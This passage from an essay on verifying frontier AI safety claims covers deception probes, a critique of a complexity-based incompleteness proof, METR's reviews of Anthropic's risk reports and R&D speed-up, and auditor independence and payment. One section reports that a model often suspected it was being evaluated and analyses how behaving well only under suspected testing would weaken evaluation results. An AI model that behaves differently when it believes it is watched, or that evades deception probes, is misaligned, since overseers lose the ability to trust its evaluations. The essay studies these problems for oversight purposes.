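The evaluator would reproduce all three in an enclave, as in an attestable audit, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all of them and also flag about 100 honest ones. A person could read 110 responses, so the probe would be useful. But it may miss deception that doesn't resemble its training examples, so finding no deception would be no more conclusive than a passed test.

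Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and rely on agreement between the three methods. That is reasonable only if the methods don't tend to fail together, and separately written programs often do fail together. The size of frontier models is another obstacle. They think probes and some patching are practical in enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not practical for models above 405 billion.

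### Does mathematics rule out a complete verifier?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that formal proof has a built-in limit too. The argument uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

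Hasan considers records that contain an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. He proves by contradiction that for any sound proof system, there is a number n such that the proof system can't prove any statement of the form "record x complies with its policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

1. Suppose the system can prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000.
2. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print its x.
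3. This program is short. It contains the rules of the proof system, a search loop and the number 1,000,000, perhaps 100,000 bits in all.
4. So K(x) is at most 100,000. But the system is sound and has proved that K(x) is greater than 1,000,000, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct and closely follows a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed system can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. It shows only that the system cannot prove a record has both compliance and high complexity, because the system cannot prove the high complexity.

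The payment gateway is a counterexample. Suppose the policy limits each payment to £100, and a record contains a payment of £40 along with an invoice full of random characters. Any system that can do arithmetic can prove that 40 ≤ 100, however complex the invoice is, so it can certify every compliant record under this policy. It can't prove that the invoice is complex, but the policy doesn't require that proof.

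Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output. That is good engineering, as the Airlock for AI agents illustrates, but it wouldn't help if his conclusion were true. The program that checks the proofs also uses a fixed proof system, so a record that the system can't certify would have no valid proof.

No sound system can prove every true claim about all runs of a program. If one could, a computer could search for a proof and a violation at the same time and would always find one or the other, which would solve the halting problem. For a claim like "the risk is low", a validation team gets stuck earlier because it has no formal statement to prove.

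### Repeating tests and reviewing arguments

When there is no proof to check, a separate team can repeat the developer's tests, apply its own methods, or review the developer's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, calls the first a confirmation assessment, which checks the developer's findings, and the second a robustness assessment, which tests whether the conclusion still holds when an outsider uses different methods.

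A confirmation assessment is easier if the developer and the team use the same software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes a free tool for this, Inspect. An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. To rerun a test, the team needs the test files from the developer and the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools. It can then read a log of everything the model did.

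Language models' outputs are partly random, so the team's results will rarely match the developer's exactly. Suppose the developer found 3 failures in 1,000 runs and the team finds 9 in another 1,000. Even if the true failure rate is the same in both, the 12 failures will split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. The team should run more tests before accusing anyone of misreporting.

Rerunning the developer's test also repeats its mistakes. If the scorer overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, the second run will reproduce the developer's low failure rate. The team can catch some of these mistakes by reading a sample of the logs, but it needs other tests to find dangers that the developer's tasks don't cover.

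METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, uses its own tests. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing whether the model could dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. One of its five tasks was a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was not paid for the work, and it did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

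For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself. This is faster than a full robustness assessment, but METR had to take most of the scores on trust. In both cases METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This falls short of IEEE's definition of managerial independence, which lets checkers report without the developer's approval.

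A review of reasoning can expose a weak argument even when its conclusion is right. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that a staff survey supporting the argument was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

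METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A proof checker would simply have rejected the argument, as Lean rejects a faulty proof even when the theorem is true. METR's staff could supply better reasons because they understood the subject.

Reviews vary greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a review for METR of the "low" rating from August. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

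Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the August report. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal documents, messages and code, and checked the draft for misrepresentations and omissions. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. The model had broader access than Jurkovic and colleagues did, but a Claude model assessing a report about Claude models has very little independence.

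### When the model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves much the same in tests as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times, the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, and it never misbehaves. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below 0.3%. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%.

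| Total runs without misbehaviour | Limit if suspicion makes no difference | Limit if only unsuspecting runs count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 4% |
| 25,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The second row shows the effect of a separate team repeating the developer's 1,000 runs. In the worst case, the combined limit is still more than ten times the limit the developer would have reported alone. The two teams' results would match, but both would be wrong about ordinary use.

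The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved. A model can consider that it might be in a test and behave no differently, and it may have the same thought during real work. A model could also suspect a test without writing this down, so even the remaining 4% may not be reliable.

A team can compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test and when it does not, or build tests from records of real work so that they are harder to recognise as tests. Both methods require access to what the model writes while it reasons. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for a pilot study of agents the companies use internally.

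### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If each model helps build the next, outsiders may have less time to assess a model before a stronger one replaces it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and were unpaid but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it could redo Anthropic's analysis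 of those models but not the measurements.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, the METR team was not unanimous, and the underlying estimates vary a good deal.

| What METR looked at | Speed-up | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
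| Anthropic's combined benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 from errors in the scores; 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis |
| The same analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
| Staff members' estimates of their own speed-up, from informal polls | 12 times | METR treated this as very loose evidence |

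News reports left out some of the conditions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and does not mention well-specified tasks.

METR published a second document on the same day, about what Anthropic had told the public in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

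METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems fair because, although 1.97 is below two, a reader who saw only "not yet twice" could easily imagine 1.3.

METR's own "about twice" doesn't contradict Anthropic's sentence, however, because Anthropic compared research with and without AI, while METR compared the pace in October 2026 with an earlier period. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The true figure could be higher, because this leaves out any help that AI was already giving in the earlier period. Anyone formalising "twice as fast" would first have to choose between the two comparisons.

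METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### What Anthropic removed and how it responded

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both documents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

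From this disclosure, readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't judge the missing evidence themselves. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A developer with a secret proof could publish a zero-knowledge certificate that the proof is valid, but nobody could produce one for METR's conclusion, because no fixed rules determine what conclusion follows from fifteen interviews and a set of internal metrics.

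Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

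Ajeya Cotra of METR had already gone further than the official review, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. A subpoena would give a second group the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided Congress kept it secret.

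### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
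| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted about the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had far more inside information than it would in a normal pre-release test, but it studied only one topic and depended on the company's records. Its light review of the "low" rating is closer to the first level, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's account.

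The proposal also requires auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. This is the same idea as putting an expiry date on a proof's approval, but frontier models change much more often than the gateway. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within weeks of Mythos 5.1, so a finding about one model can soon be out of date for the company as a whole.

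### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have common standards to audit against.

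Anthropic began its own arrangement in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

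Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

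He wrote this before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but it appeared because Anthropic allowed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on this point because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

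Licensed verification organisations would have authority that a developer couldn't withdraw. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed an early version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to work out how to check them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, and the government could revoke the licence of any organisation that did poor work. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have made certification voluntary but offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm.

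Competition among verifiers could produce better methods than a government agency would devise, but it could also reward leniency. If developers choose and pay the verifier, an organisation that finds too many problems may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies faced this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. If certification also protected developers from lawsuits, a lenient certificate could leave injured people without compensation.

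*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors and for a body to inspect them, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Plants there used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely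 to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

A levy on developers could pay for a similar fund for AI auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few firms can assess a frontier model, while many can measure smoke from a chimney. The Gujarat inspectors could also take a second reading of the same chimney, whereas someone repeating METR's work would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence and would then have to interpret it themselves.
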